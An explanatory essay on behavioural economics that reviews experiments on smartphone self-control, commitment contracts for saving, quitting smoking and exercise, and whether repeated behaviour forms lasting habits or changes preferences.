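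Both groups said afterwards that their use was closer to their ideal. The treatment itself could have produced this approval, but the researchers had also asked participants at the start whether they wanted to use their phones less. Improvements on the combined survey measures were two to three times as large among people who had started with an above-average interest in restricting their use.

The last survey came at the end of the paid weeks. Phone Dashboard kept recording use for six more weeks, during which the people who had been paid used the apps less. But nobody asked participants in those weeks how strongly they felt drawn to the apps, so the experiment has no evidence about whether they also wanted them less.

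### From 22 minutes to 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues also estimated how much people would use the apps in the long run if they had no self-control problems. Their model combines temptation, which makes an hour on the apps seem worth more at the time than it would have seemed in advance, and habit, which makes current use increase later demand.

They measured temptation in dollars. A payment of $2.50 an hour removed 56 minutes of daily use, so if demand follows a straight line, removing a full hour would take $2.68. In their first three weeks the limits removed about 24 minutes. Allcott and colleagues assumed that the limits eliminated temptation completely, which makes temptation equal to the payment that would have had the same effect:

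$2.68 × (24.3 ÷ 60) ≈ $1.09 an hour

A tax of that size would bring people down to the amount they would choose for themselves in advance.

They estimated habit from the weeks after the payments. To match the reductions of 19 and 12 minutes, an extra minute a day over three weeks has to add about 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three after that. If someone keeps up the extra minute indefinitely, these additions come to about 0.49 minutes. Removing temptation therefore saves 24 minutes directly and then more as the habit weakens, until the total reaches

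24 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of the original 153.

About half of the 48 minutes comes from a measured effect and the other half from the habit multiplier. If the multiplier applied to the limits, their effect should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that habits may respond differently to payments than to self-control tools, or that people's motivation to use the limits faded.

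Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Many users could extend their limits, so the limits probably didn't remove all temptation. Alternative methods put temptation at between about $1 and $3 an hour. The 22 minutes is therefore a much firmer result than the 31%, which could be too high or too low.

The participants' forecasts are a problem for the idea of a fully rational addict. They had three weeks' notice of the payments, and on average they correctly predicted that cutting down would make it easier to use the apps less afterwards. A person who acted on this would have started early. Under the model, full foresight would have cut use by about 16 minutes a day before the payments began, but the actual cut in the second half of the notice period was about 2 minutes, as if participants didn't know about the habit. They also slightly underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes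 a day in the group with neither treatment, so they were mostly but not entirely sophisticated.

### Desire or habit?

In a June 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to their experiment and kept the estimate of about a third, with several reservations. The study took place at the start of the pandemic, when people were using their phones more, though answers about 2019 and 2020 gave no clear sign that self-control problems had changed. Platforms have since added much more short video. The participants had chosen to take part and were not representative of American adults, although reweighting them to match the population made the estimate larger. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, and offering the same tool without guidance would probably have had less effect.

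These reservations don't bear on whether the payments changed what people wanted. On that question, the economists say only that habit formation could reflect learning or investment that benefits users. In the original paper, they suggested more specifically that people may have learned something during the paid weeks and then forgotten it, neglected online friendships that took time to revive, or stopped reaching for the phone automatically at cues such as waking up. Stigler and Becker would call the neglected friendships a loss of capital, which makes an hour online less rewarding without changing tastes. Losing that reflex isn't obviously a change in desire either, since people can pick up a phone without wanting anything in particular. Any of these could produce reductions of 19 and then 12 minutes.

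Comparing limits with and without delays may help to separate passing urges from lasting wants, and the economists are doing this in unfinished work with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer. A user who has to decide now whether to have more Instagram in two minutes may feel less tempted than one who can have it immediately, so her answer should be closer to her considered preference. If a two-minute wait changes many people's minds, the desire that the limits were holding back was brief.

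To find out whether the payments had weakened the desire itself, researchers would need to question people again some weeks after the last payment. Allcott and colleagues asked people how much the limits were worth to them before the payments started, but not afterward. If the paid participants then offered less for limits than other participants and reported less trouble putting the phone down, their desire for the apps would probably have weakened. If they offered just as much while using the apps less, they would be like Lena at the gym, still feeling the pull and resisting it.

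## Do commitment contracts work, and does the effect outlast the penalty?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song stopped their payments to see what would last, but they left the time limits running until the study ended. Economists have sometimes gone back to people months or years after a commitment contract ended. Two of these follow-ups come from the same rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. After two and a half years, savers had lost more than half of their gains, but six months after the bank had settled all the forfeits, smokers were still more likely to have quit.

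### Locked savings

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, describes the Green Bank of Caraga's first commitment contract, a savings account. Each client chose a date or a target balance and could not withdraw money until reaching it. The bank made exceptions only for a hospital bill, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Clients did not have to make further deposits. The account paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary account, so the lock was the only thing a client gained by choosing it.

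The economists surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had divided at random into three groups. Marketers visited the first group, talked to them about saving, helped them set a goal and offered the locked account. The second group got the same talk without the offer, and the third got no visit. Of the 710 clients who heard the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account.

Ashraf and colleagues compared everyone they had picked for the offer, including those who refused it, with everyone in the group that got no visit. Comparing only the 202 who accepted with everybody else would have overstated the account's effect, because people who ask for a lock on their savings probably want to save more than their neighbours do. After twelve months, the savings at the bank of those picked for the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of the unvisited group. This difference, called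 an intention-to-treat effect, was 81% of what those picked for the offer had at the start.

The gain was uneven. About half of the account holders never added to the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within the year. The estimate was also imprecise, with a standard error of 244 pesos. The difference from the group that got only the talk was 288 pesos, which could easily be due to chance. The lock looks better when measured by the share of clients who raised their savings by more than a fifth, which a few large balances can't dominate. That share was 6.4 percentage points higher among clients picked for the offer than among those who got only the talk.

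The baseline survey included hypothetical choices between money sooner and more money later. Women whose answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, as one would expect if they were binding themselves. The difference among men was small and could be chance. But restricting withdrawals can also keep money from other people, so some women may have been protecting their savings from their husbands rather than from their own later choices. In a follow-up survey, married women who had received the offer reported slightly more say in household decisions. One client who missed her goal complained that her husband would not let her save.

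Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, checked the bank's records after 32 months. The gain had shrunk to 164 pesos, or 33%, and was no longer statistically significant. They consider four explanations. The account may have needed continued marketing, since clients who reached their goals generally didn't set new ones and the bank didn't prompt them to. Clients or their relatives may have found ways to return to the old level of spending. Some clients may have moved to other commitments, such as fixed-term deposits, but the bank's records of total savings included these and showed no lasting increase. Finally, clients may have decided they had saved more than they really wanted to. This fits poorly with the survey after the first year, in which people who had received the offer were more likely than others to say they regretted spending.

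Under the first two explanations, the savers are like Ruth, the gym member who stops going when her forfeit ends. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody took the account away from them and they could have locked up their money again. The estimate of the first year's gain was also too imprecise to show how much of it disappeared. Still, a year of saving in a locked account doesn't seem to have led many clients to save without one. However, among women who gave present-biased answers, those offered the account were more likely to describe themselves as disciplined savers, though it had not raised their savings by more than it raised other women's.

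### Smokers' deposits

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank on a contract for smokers. Bank staff approached people who were smoking in the street, gave all of them a pamphlet on quitting, and offered the contract to 781 of the 2,000 who joined the study. A smoker who signed opened an account with at least 50 pesos (about $1), and in most cases a collector then came every week for further deposits. After six months, the smoker took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. He got his money back without interest if he passed, and the bank gave it all to charity if he failed or didn't turn up.

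Only 83 people, or 11%, signed. Of those, 74% had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who refused. By the end they had put in about 550 pesos on average, a fifth of a month's income and roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Two-thirds failed the test and lost their money.

People offered the contract, whether or not they signed, were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. This is weak evidence of quitting, because participants knew the test date weeks ahead and might pass after only a few days without cigarettes. Giné and colleagues therefore put more weight on a second test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake and participants had at most a day or two of notice. The bank paid everyone 30 pesos for taking part. People who had been offered the contract were still 3.4 to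 5.7 points more likely to pass. In the control group, 9% to 15% had quit, depending on how one counts the people the bank couldn't find.

Among the trials here with a hard penalty, this one comes closest to a proper test of persistence, and the effect did persist. Smoking may be a favourable case, because six months without nicotine may weaken the craving for it, whereas six months without access to savings gives people no obvious reason to lose interest in spending them. But a urine test can't distinguish an ex-smoker who no longer wants to smoke from one who resists a cigarette every evening.

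The published percentages also give reason to doubt that the contract caused all of the lasting effect. In the study's largest wave, the bank offered the contract to 515 people, and 49 signed. At twelve months, about 59 of the 515 passed the test, compared with about 44 expected at the control group's rate. Only nine of those who passed had signed, so signers can account for at most nine of the about fifteen extra quitters, and the rest had turned the contract down. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the offer may have made quitting seem more desirable or more feasible, in which case part of the lasting effect was a change of mind that needed no forfeit. Chance could also explain the extra quitters, since the difference in that wave was only marginally significant.

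### Deposits against rewards

Smokers can also be paid to quit. Giné and colleagues compare their results with two American studies by Kevin Volpp and others. In the first, modest bonuses from a veterans' hospital raised quitting in the short term but not for good. In the second, a workplace programme paid $250 for passing a test at six months and $400 at twelve, and more people quit for good.

In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), Scott Halpern and colleagues compared deposits and rewards among 2,538 employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. Some could earn about $800 for quitting. Others were asked to deposit $150 of their own money, which they would get back with a further $650 if they quit. Of those assigned to a reward programme, 90% accepted, while only 14% accepted a deposit programme. At six months,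 15.7% of everyone assigned to rewards had stayed off cigarettes, against 10.2% of everyone assigned to deposits and 6.0% of people who got the usual help. The reward programmes kept their advantage through twelve months.

Although rewards produced more quitters overall, Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits did better among the 14% of people who would have accepted either programme, with a quit rate 13 percentage points higher. People seem to work harder to avoid losing $150 than to win a little more, but few will deposit the money. A public health agency that wants the most quitters should therefore pay rewards, but the trial suggests that a deposit is the better choice for someone prepared to risk one.

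### Self-chosen penalties at work

Savers and smokers made one decision and lived with it for months, whereas Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, let people decide repeatedly. They ran a thirteen-month experiment in a data entry firm in Mysore, India. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, puts the workforce at 102 in *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. Workers earned 0.03 rupees for each field they typed correctly, plus 15 rupees a day for turning up.

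On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. A worker who met it got the usual rate, and one who missed it got half the usual rate for everything she had typed that day. Economists call this a dominated contract because it never pays more than the ordinary one and sometimes pays less, so a worker with no self-control problem has no reason to choose it. Workers set a target above zero, and so accepted the risk of a penalty, 36% of the time. The contract raised the output of those who accepted it by 6%, the same effect as an 18% increase in the piece rate. Averaged over everyone offered the choice, the increase was about 2%.

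The researchers got an independent measure of present bias by randomly assigning each worker's weekly payday. Output was 8% higher on payday than at the start of the pay week, presumably because the money was about to arrive. Ordinary impatience can't explain this, since workers would have to discount the future by 4% a day. Workers with above-average payday effects were 49% more likely to choose targets, and the targets they accepted raised their output by 28%.

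The match between workers and contracts also improved with practice. Many workers tried the targets early on. After two months, workers with large payday effects were 20 percentage points more likely to choose targets than workers with small ones. Payday effects did not change with experience, so the workers seem to have learned to manage their present bias without getting rid of it. Each target covered one day, so the extra output measures the penalty's effect while it is in force.

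Present bias should make people keener to bind themselves further in advance, but workers were no more likely to set a target the evening before than on the morning itself. Kaur and colleagues think this was because workers were uncertain about things such as network speed and their journey to work, much of which was settled by the time they reached the office. When there was little uncertainty, workers did set more targets the evening before. This explanation is plausible, but the economists looked for it only after seeing the result.

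### Hard and soft commitments

All these contracts were hard commitments, with real money or access at stake, but they also involved softer pressures. When the bank promised smokers a weekly visit from a deposit collector, 12% signed, against 4% of those who had to take their deposits to a branch. The visits may have made it embarrassing to abandon the attempt, but they also saved people a trip, and we can't tell from these figures which mattered more.

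Soft methods alone did little in the Philippine trials. Savers who got a visit and a written goal but no lock ended the year with 124 pesos more than the control group, a difference well within the range of chance. Giné and colleagues gave a third group of smokers wallet cards with pictures such as diseased lungs. Nearly everyone took one, but a year later only 40% remembered the cards and knew where they were, and 6% used them. The cards had no detectable effect on quitting.

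The American pension plan Save More Tomorrow did much better without any penalty. Workers agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into their pension, and can leave the plan by filling in a form. According to Ashraf and colleagues, members' saving rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. Workers chose to join rather than being randomly assigned, so some of them might have saved more anyway. Members stay in the plan unless they act to leave, whereas a worker with a written goal has to act every month to keep to it. The plan relies on people's reluctance to fill in forms, so it can work without a penalty or a new attitude to money.

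### Forfeits that are too small

Two-thirds of the smokers who signed lost their deposits, which raises the question of whether people choose contracts that suit them. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied this with another bank on Mindanao and 913 people from low-income areas. Everyone got a personal savings plan and a free account. She offered half of them an account that committed them to fixed deposits every week or two, with a penalty for defaulting that they set themselves and that would go to charity. She offered another quarter a locked account like the Green Bank's, and made the rest no further offer.

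Of the people offered the instalment account, 27% accepted. By the date of their savings goals, about 130 days later on average, the whole group, including those who refused, had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which had saved an average of 27. More people (42%) accepted the locked account, which has no penalty for missed deposits, but the gain was only about a third as large.

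Despite these averages, 55% of the clients with instalment accounts defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters stopped right after opening the account, so they had almost no savings to offset the penalty. John found that most clients either stopped immediately or completed every instalment. Some may have stopped for good reason, such as losing a job, but bad luck would strike at different points in the plan. She concludes that many had probably chosen penalties too low to make them save.

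The gym example shows how this can happen. On the day, going is worth −1 to the woman, so only a forfeit above 1 will get her there. Suppose she believes that she will give the 10 units of health a weight of 0.58, when it will really be 0.5. She then expects a visit that takes 6 units of effort to be worth

−6 + 0.58 × 10 = −0.2

so a forfeit of 0.5 seems more than enough. On the day she stays at home and pays, when without the contract she would have stayed at home for nothing.

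Economists call her partially sophisticated, because she knows that she has a self-control problem but underestimates it. Only someone who believes her weight is between 0.55 and 0.6 would accept a forfeit of 0.5. Someone who knew the true weight would reject it as useless, and someone who expected a weight above 0.6 would expect to go anyway. A much larger forfeit would be safer, but she would also have to pay it in weeks when she was ill.

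John's data fit this account. Among people with the same degree of present bias, the more sophisticated were less likely to open an instalment account, and those who did open one chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Her measure of sophistication was only a proxy, combining present-biased survey answers with people's reports of how tempted they felt. People who default may also still benefit from trying. Several of the smokers who failed their test said they had spent less on cigarettes.

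John also reviewed earlier trials and found that most people who take up a commitment don't follow through. The table gives some of her figures, which are only roughly comparable because she had to define success differently for each kind of contract.

| Commitment | Accepted | Followed through, among those who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a goal amount | 28% (date goals included) | 10% reached the amount within a year |
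| Instalment plan with a self-chosen penalty | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Smokers' deposits | 11% | 34% passed the test at six months |
| Promise to deposit a future tax refund | 37% | 43% deposited it |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | About 14% | 34% attended at least one |
| Commercial bets on one's own weight loss | Only people who bet | 20% won |

The data entry workers in Mysore did better. John attributes this to their contract, in which the researchers fixed large stakes and the workers set cautious targets for themselves. In the gym example, a large, fixed forfeit would protect a partially sophisticated woman in the same way, because she could no longer choose one that was too small.

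### Contracts to exercise less

In the experiment with 1,248 gym members described earlier, Carrera and colleagues tested whether people who accept a contract are trying to control themselves at all. Each participant chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if she went to the gym at least 8 times in the next four weeks. Of the participants, 64% accepted this contract, 49% accepted one for 12 visits and 32% accepted one for 16. As in Mysore, the contract couldn't pay more than the alternative, so these acceptance rates look like strong evidence that people know they have a self-control problem.

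The economists then offered the reverse, a contract that paid $80 only if the member went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. People who accepted a contract to go more were also more likely to accept one to go less. A few people may exercise too much and want to be stopped, but it is hard to think of a self-control problem that would explain accepting both. Carrera and colleagues checked whether participants had confused the two offers or weren't taking them seriously, and neither explained the result. They conclude that many people make errors in valuing contracts. Some may also accept because they feel they ought to.

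The experiment included a more sensitive measure of how much people want to change their own behaviour. A member who expects to visit 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay $12, the other $4 is what she thinks the extra motivation to go is worth. On this measure, members valued each extra visit an incentive produced at between $1.78 and $3.00. So on average they knew they had trouble going as often as they wanted. But members who valued the motivation more were no more likely than others to accept a contract.

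Carrera and colleagues told some gym members how often they had gone in the past and that members tended to overestimate their visits. These members then valued the push more, but accepted fewer contracts to go more often. John's more sophisticated savers had also avoided commitment. The two trials suggest that many people sign penalty contracts because they don't expect to pay. In the experiment on phone use, by contrast, people who valued time limits more also reported more signs of addiction. The limits carried no penalty, so people who were too optimistic about their self-control had little to lose by accepting one.

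Gym members randomly assigned the 12-visit contract went 3.5 more times over the four weeks than they would have otherwise. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who accepted contracts were worse off on average, by the equivalent of $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16. Many missed their target and lost the $80. Others put off going in the first weeks, then went too often in the last ones to save the money. Paying every member a fixed amount per visit avoids both problems, and they estimate that it did much more good than contracts that raised attendance equally.

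The estimated size of these losses depends on a model of present bias in which the average member gave the future a weight of 0.55 but believed the weight was 0.84. The acceptance of contracts in both directions is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on any model. Carrera and colleagues point out that neither result need hold outside gyms. The workers in Mysore, who sorted themselves fairly well, chose targets for months and saw the consequences in their pay, whereas gym members decided once, without feedback to learn from.

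### Why commitment contracts are rare

If present bias is as common as these estimates suggest, the market for commitment devices should be larger than it is. David Laibson posed this puzzle in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015). Naivety is part of the answer, and Ashraf and colleagues note that a bank has little reason to offer a locked account if it thinks too few clients recognise their own present bias.

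Uncertainty can deter even someone who knows herself perfectly from signing a commitment contract. Suppose a gym visit brings a woman 10 units of health, and the effort it takes varies from week to week, with any value from 0 to 20 equally likely. She correctly expects to give the health benefit a weight of 0.5 when she decides whether to go. Without a contract, she goes whenever the effort is below 5, though in advance she would want to go whenever it is below 10. A forfeit of 5 for each missed visit would make her do so. It helps in the quarter of weeks when the effort is between 5 and 10, by 2.5 on average, or about 0.6 a week overall. But in the half of weeks when the effort is above 10, she is right to stay at home and must still pay the 5, which costs her an average of 2.5 a week. With these numbers, no forfeit of any size is worth accepting.

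Theory often predicts that few people will want commitment contracts, so the acceptance rates in the trials are surprisingly high. Carrera and colleagues suggest that errors in valuing contracts may help explain the difference. Researchers also offer contracts to people at home or in the street, whereas people outside a trial have to look for one themselves.

Commitment may also be more common than the market for contracts suggests. Ashraf and colleagues mention the Christmas clubs of the early twentieth century, which held Americans to a schedule of deposits, and roscas, savings groups whose members pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it. J-PAL (2021) reviewed twelve trials of twenty-one commitment savings products and concluded that none of the designs suits everyone.

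Laibson's own answer to the puzzle is that employers and other institutions bind people without saying so. Kaur and colleagues explain why an employer would do this. A firm loses money when a worker puts off her work, so it gains from curbing her present bias, while cigarette makers do not. It can do so through measures such as fixed hours, minimum output and assembly lines that nobody can slow down. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2010), in *Self-Control and the Development of Work Arrangements*, interpret the move from farms to factories partly in these terms. On this view, a naive worker can benefit from a commitment she would never have bought, because she accepts the fixed hours for the wage.

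This reply is hard to test because firms have other reasons for the same rules. Idle machines cost money, teams need their members present at the same time, and employers want more effort whether or not workers do. Kaur and colleagues accept this and claim only that self-control may be a further reason. Their best evidence is that workers chose penalties when they could have had the same pay without them. Several workers also asked managers to hold back their wages for weeks at a time so they could save for something large.

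If employers do bind people in this way, they also bind some workers who don't need it. In Kaur and colleagues' model in a companion paper, people without present bias may have to accept strict monitoring or steep penalties because firms can't tell them apart from people who have it. But the arrangement has an advantage over the Green Bank's locked account. The bank's clients had to choose a new goal each time they reached the old one, and mostly didn't, while fixed hours apply every working day unless the worker resigns.

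## Does repeating an action make people want it?

Fixed working hours make people repeat the same acts every day, whether or not they feel like it. Pascal expected such repetition to change an unbeliever who kept going to mass, and parents who insist on piano practice often hope the child will end up wanting to play. If they are right, a person who binds herself for long enough could change her preferences and then no longer need the binding.

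Economists and psychologists mean different things by "habit", so they would look for different things to answer this question. For economists, a person has a habit when having done something before makes it more enjoyable or easier now. For psychologists, a habit is a response that a familiar setting triggers automatically. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits*, describe it as something people can start without intending to and finish with little conscious control.

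Suppose the gym has a fourth member, Ines. Omar, whose effort has fallen from 6 to 4, goes because a visit is now worth it to him. Ines used to weigh the effort against the health benefit, but now she goes because it is six o'clock on Tuesday and her bag is by the door. She is usually on the treadmill before she thinks about whether to go. If a doctor told them both that the exercise was doing them no good, Omar would stop, but Ines might still end up there the next Tuesday. If the gym started opening only in the mornings, Omar would still find exercise easy, but Ines would lose her cue.

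Ines's habit doesn't remove any of her options or change any of her desires. Lena's resolve doesn't either, but Lena has to hold on to her decision every week, while Ines doesn't have to decide anything. Rewards can still help create a habit like Ines's. According to *Habits in Dual Process Models*, they matter while a person is learning to connect the setting with the act, but much less once the connection exists.

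### Stale popcorn

Laboratory animals trained for a long time to press a lever for food keep pressing it after they are full. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) looked for something similar in people who eat popcorn at the movies. In a pilot survey, 17 of 22 people said they ate it for the taste.

The psychologists recruited 98 people before a film at a campus cinema. They gave each person a box of popcorn and a bottle of water, and showed them six trailers that they were supposedly there to rate. They randomly gave some people popcorn made an hour earlier and the rest popcorn that was a week old. They weighed the boxes before and after, and asked people how much they liked their popcorn and how often they ate popcorn at the movies.

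Habitual popcorn eaters disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged about 2.7, compared with 3.6 for the fresh popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the movies ate 30 percentage points less of the box when it was stale, while habitual eaters ate about 63% of the box whether it was stale or fresh.

Neal and colleagues also tried two ways of breaking the habit. First, they served the same popcorn to 60 people watching music videos in a campus meeting room, where the habitual eaters ate only about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. In a second experiment, with 89 people at the cinema, they put a handle on the box so that people had to hold it in one hand and eat with the other. Habitual eaters who used their normal eating hand ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, or slightly more (about 45% of the box against 40%, according to the Lumen Learning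 textbook page *Healthy Habits*). Those who used the other hand ate 13 percentage points less when the popcorn was stale, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

This is good evidence of automatic behaviour, and the people had not come to want what they were eating. Frequent eaters didn't like even the fresh popcorn detectably more than other people did. The psychologists couldn't assign people to years of eating popcorn, so frequent eaters may have differed from the others in other ways. They weren't indifferent to taste, though, since they were choosy in the meeting room. The claim that they ate equal amounts of fresh and stale popcorn is imprecise. In the first experiment they ate an estimated 10 percentage points less of the stale popcorn, and the sample was so small that the true gap could have been zero or twice as large.

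In the later *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, Wood criticises the older view that habits oppose goals. She argues that habits guide people alongside their goals and help them achieve long-term ones. A woman who wants to exercise for the rest of her life may well do better being like Ines than like Lena. But she risks continuing for a while after she stops wanting the result, like someone eating week-old popcorn out of habit.

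### The habit stock

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave the economists' idea its standard form in 1988, in a theory of addiction. They used a habit stock, the accumulated past behaviour that makes the same behaviour more attractive or less costly now. In the gym example, let S be a woman's habit stock, which starts at 0, and suppose that

effort of a visit = 6 − 0.25S

next week's S = 0.8S, plus 1 if she goes this week

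The stock therefore shrinks by a fifth every week, and each visit adds 1. As before, she visits without being paid only if the effort is below 5, which requires a stock above 4.

Suppose someone pays her to go once a week for eight weeks. The table shows what would happen if the payments stopped at different points.

| Weekly visits so far | Habit stock | Effort of the next visit | Value of going unpaid |
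|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 5.26 | −0.26 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 5.01 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 4.16 | 4.96 | +0.04 |
| 8, then one missed week | 3.33 | 5.17 | −0.17 |

The payment has to be above 1 to get her to make the first visit, but only above 0.01 for the eighth. After eight paid visits, she keeps going without payment. If the payments had ended after seven, she would have stopped, and anyone watching would have concluded that they had no lasting effect.

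If she has the flu one week, the effort goes back up to 5.17, she stays at home the week after as well, and the stock fades towards nothing. Years of practice wouldn't prevent this, because weekly visits can never push the stock above 5, and one missed week then leaves it no higher than 4. Real gym members do come back from holidays, so a saving of 0.25 units of effort per unit of stock is probably too low for some of them. If each unit of stock saved 0.4 units of effort, four paid visits would be enough to get her started, and after years of visits she could miss three weeks in a row, but not four, and still return.

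It would take much less to rescue this habit than to create it. In the original example, a bonus of 0.2 for each of the three visits after the flu would bring her stock back above 4.

The woman in the example thinks only about the visit in front of her. Becker and Murphy's consumer also takes into account that today's choice will affect how later ones feel. For such a person, doing more of something now leads to doing more of it later if

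(σ + 2d) × U_cS > −U_SS

σ is how heavily she discounts the future, and d is the share of the stock that fades in each period, which is 0.2 at the gym. U_cS is how much an extra unit of stock adds to the value of one more visit, which is 0.25 at the gym. U_SS is how much more or less each further unit of stock benefits her than the one before. At the gym every unit saves the same effort, so U_SS is 0 and the condition holds. It can fail for a drug whose damage grows ever faster with past use, because a user who foresees the damage has a reason to use less.

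The formula does not specify why the next visit is worth more. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, point out that the standard model treats any increase caused by past behaviour as habit formation, even if the cause is social. In this model, a woman who has made friends at the gym has built up a habit stock, although she may dislike exercise as much as ever. Therefore, only some of what economists call habit is a change in preferences.

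### Paying people to start

In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) tested whether a month of payments can start a gym habit. They offered 80 University of Chicago students $25 to visit the campus gym once within a week, then offered half of them another $100 to go eight more times over the next four weeks. Another 40 students got no offer. In the seven weeks after the payments ended, the students offered the extra $100 averaged 1.24 visits a week, up from 0.60 before the experiment. Attendance hardly changed among students offered only the $25 (0.70 to 0.76) or nothing (0.59 to 0.56).

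In a second experiment, in San Diego, the economists paid every student $175 for coming to three meetings but required only some of them to use the gym, so differences in pay couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Students who had to go eight times in a month averaged 1.46 visits a week over the following 13 weeks, up from 0.52. Attendance among students with no requirement rose only from 0.81 to 1.10. By the last meeting, the students who had to go eight times had lost 0.3 kilograms on average, while those with no requirement had gained 0.6, so the visits probably weren't just replacing other exercise.

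All the gains came from students who had previously gone less than once a week. About half of those who had to make eight visits became regulars (12 of 27 in Chicago and 26 of 49 in San Diego). A habit stock would explain why students who were already regulars didn't gain, since a few extra visits add little to a stock that is near its maximum. In San Diego, these students went slightly less after the required month. Psychologists have found that paying people can weaken their wish to do something for its own sake, an effect called crowding out. That could explain the drop, but it may also be chance, since there were only 11 of these students.

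Repeated visits clearly had an effect that a single visit did not. If students had only needed to find the locker room, the $25 offer would have been enough. But psychologists think automatic responses come from steady repetition in one setting, and many students put off their required visits until late in the month, so the results don't show a habit like Ines's. They also don't show that students came to like exercise, since the economists followed visits and body measurements afterwards but not enjoyment. Students who said at the start that they wanted to exercise more were no more likely than others to increase their visits. Charness and Gneezy thought habit formation fit their results best, but admitted they couldn't readily reject other explanations.

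Acland and Levy repeated the experiment at Berkeley and followed people for longer. Their final sample was 111 students and staff who said they didn't use a gym regularly. Everyone could earn $25 for one visit. Of the 54 people who could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks, 43 did so. In the eight weeks after the payments, people with the $100 offer made 0.19 more visits a week than the rest. This roughly doubled average attendance, but from a very low level. Most people hardly changed, while a smaller group added between one and one and a half visits a week.

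Almost nobody went to the gym for four weeks over the winter break. The next semester, the remaining difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from zero. This is what one would expect if the habit fades when people stop exercising. Acland and Levy argue that it fits less well with people having learned that exercise is pleasant or having made friends, since neither should vanish in a month.

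But a new semester also brings a new timetable, so people who had been going automatically, as Ines does, would have lost their cues over the same four weeks.

Acland and Levy also asked people, just before and just after the paid month, to forecast their weekly attendance in each of five later weeks. Both groups overestimated it by one or two visits a week, which the economists interpret as naivety about present bias. The people offered $100 also failed to foresee the gain from the paid month. Both groups' forecasts fell between the two rounds, but the $100 group's fell by 0.42 visits a week less. If they had foreseen the gain, they would have included it in their first forecast, and the two groups' forecasts should have fallen equally.

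Projection bias is economists' term for the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In an earlier version of their paper, Acland and Levy estimated that the gym habit was worth as much to people as $2.60 a visit, and that people had expected it to be worth $0.16. The phone users in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment did foresee that cutting down would get easier, but hardly acted on it. Either way, people are unlikely to seek out a month of forced practice to change their tastes, even where it would work. Acland and Levy think this is one reason why gyms mostly don't sell such a month.

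Four weeks may be too short for exercise to become automatic. Acland and Levy cite a 2010 study in which Phillippa Lally and colleagues estimated that people took between 18 and 254 days to form various habits. None of these experiments paid students for more than about five weeks.

### After the payments stop

Bigger experiments have mostly found that the gains fade. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) compared 54 four-week digital programmes among 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. While the programmes ran, 45% of them significantly raised weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. Only 8% had a measurable effect after they ended, during a follow-up that lasted ten weeks according to the newspaper *Ventura Breeze*.

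That 8% amounts to about four programmes. Even if none of the 54 had a lasting effect, two or three would probably pass the usual 5% test of significance by chance, so this is very weak evidence of lasting change. But it doesn't contradict Charness and Gneezy. The people in these programmes had already joined a gym, and in most programmes they could expect to earn about $1.08 in total, whereas the students who changed most in Chicago and San Diego had rarely used a gym and stood to earn much more.

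The most effective programme paid people a nine-cent bonus for returning after a missed workout. It produced an estimated 0.40 extra visits a week, according to ZME Science, slightly more than the 0.37 from a programme that offered larger rewards of $1.75. Such a small sum might help because, as in the habit-stock example, a person who has just missed a week needs only a small push to return. But nine cents is so little that the bonus may have worked mainly as a reminder.

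Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, tried to preserve the exercise habit with a commitment contract. They studied 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company with its own gym. For four weeks, some employees could earn $10 a visit, up to three times a week. Their attendance doubled, and the economists estimate that at least 70% of the increase was new exercise rather than exercise moved from other gyms. With payments alone, only a quarter of the increase remained in the first month after the payments ended, and most of that was gone by the second.

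At the end of the paid weeks, the economists offered half of the employees in the payment scheme a contract for the next two months. An employee could put up her own money and promise to keep using the gym, and if she broke the promise, the money went to charity. Over those two months, the employees who got this offer kept half of their increase and went 50% more often than people who had never received payments. The risk of losing their money could explain this, since the contracts were still running. But the difference was still detectable a year after the payments ended and, according to the 2015 journal version, several years after.

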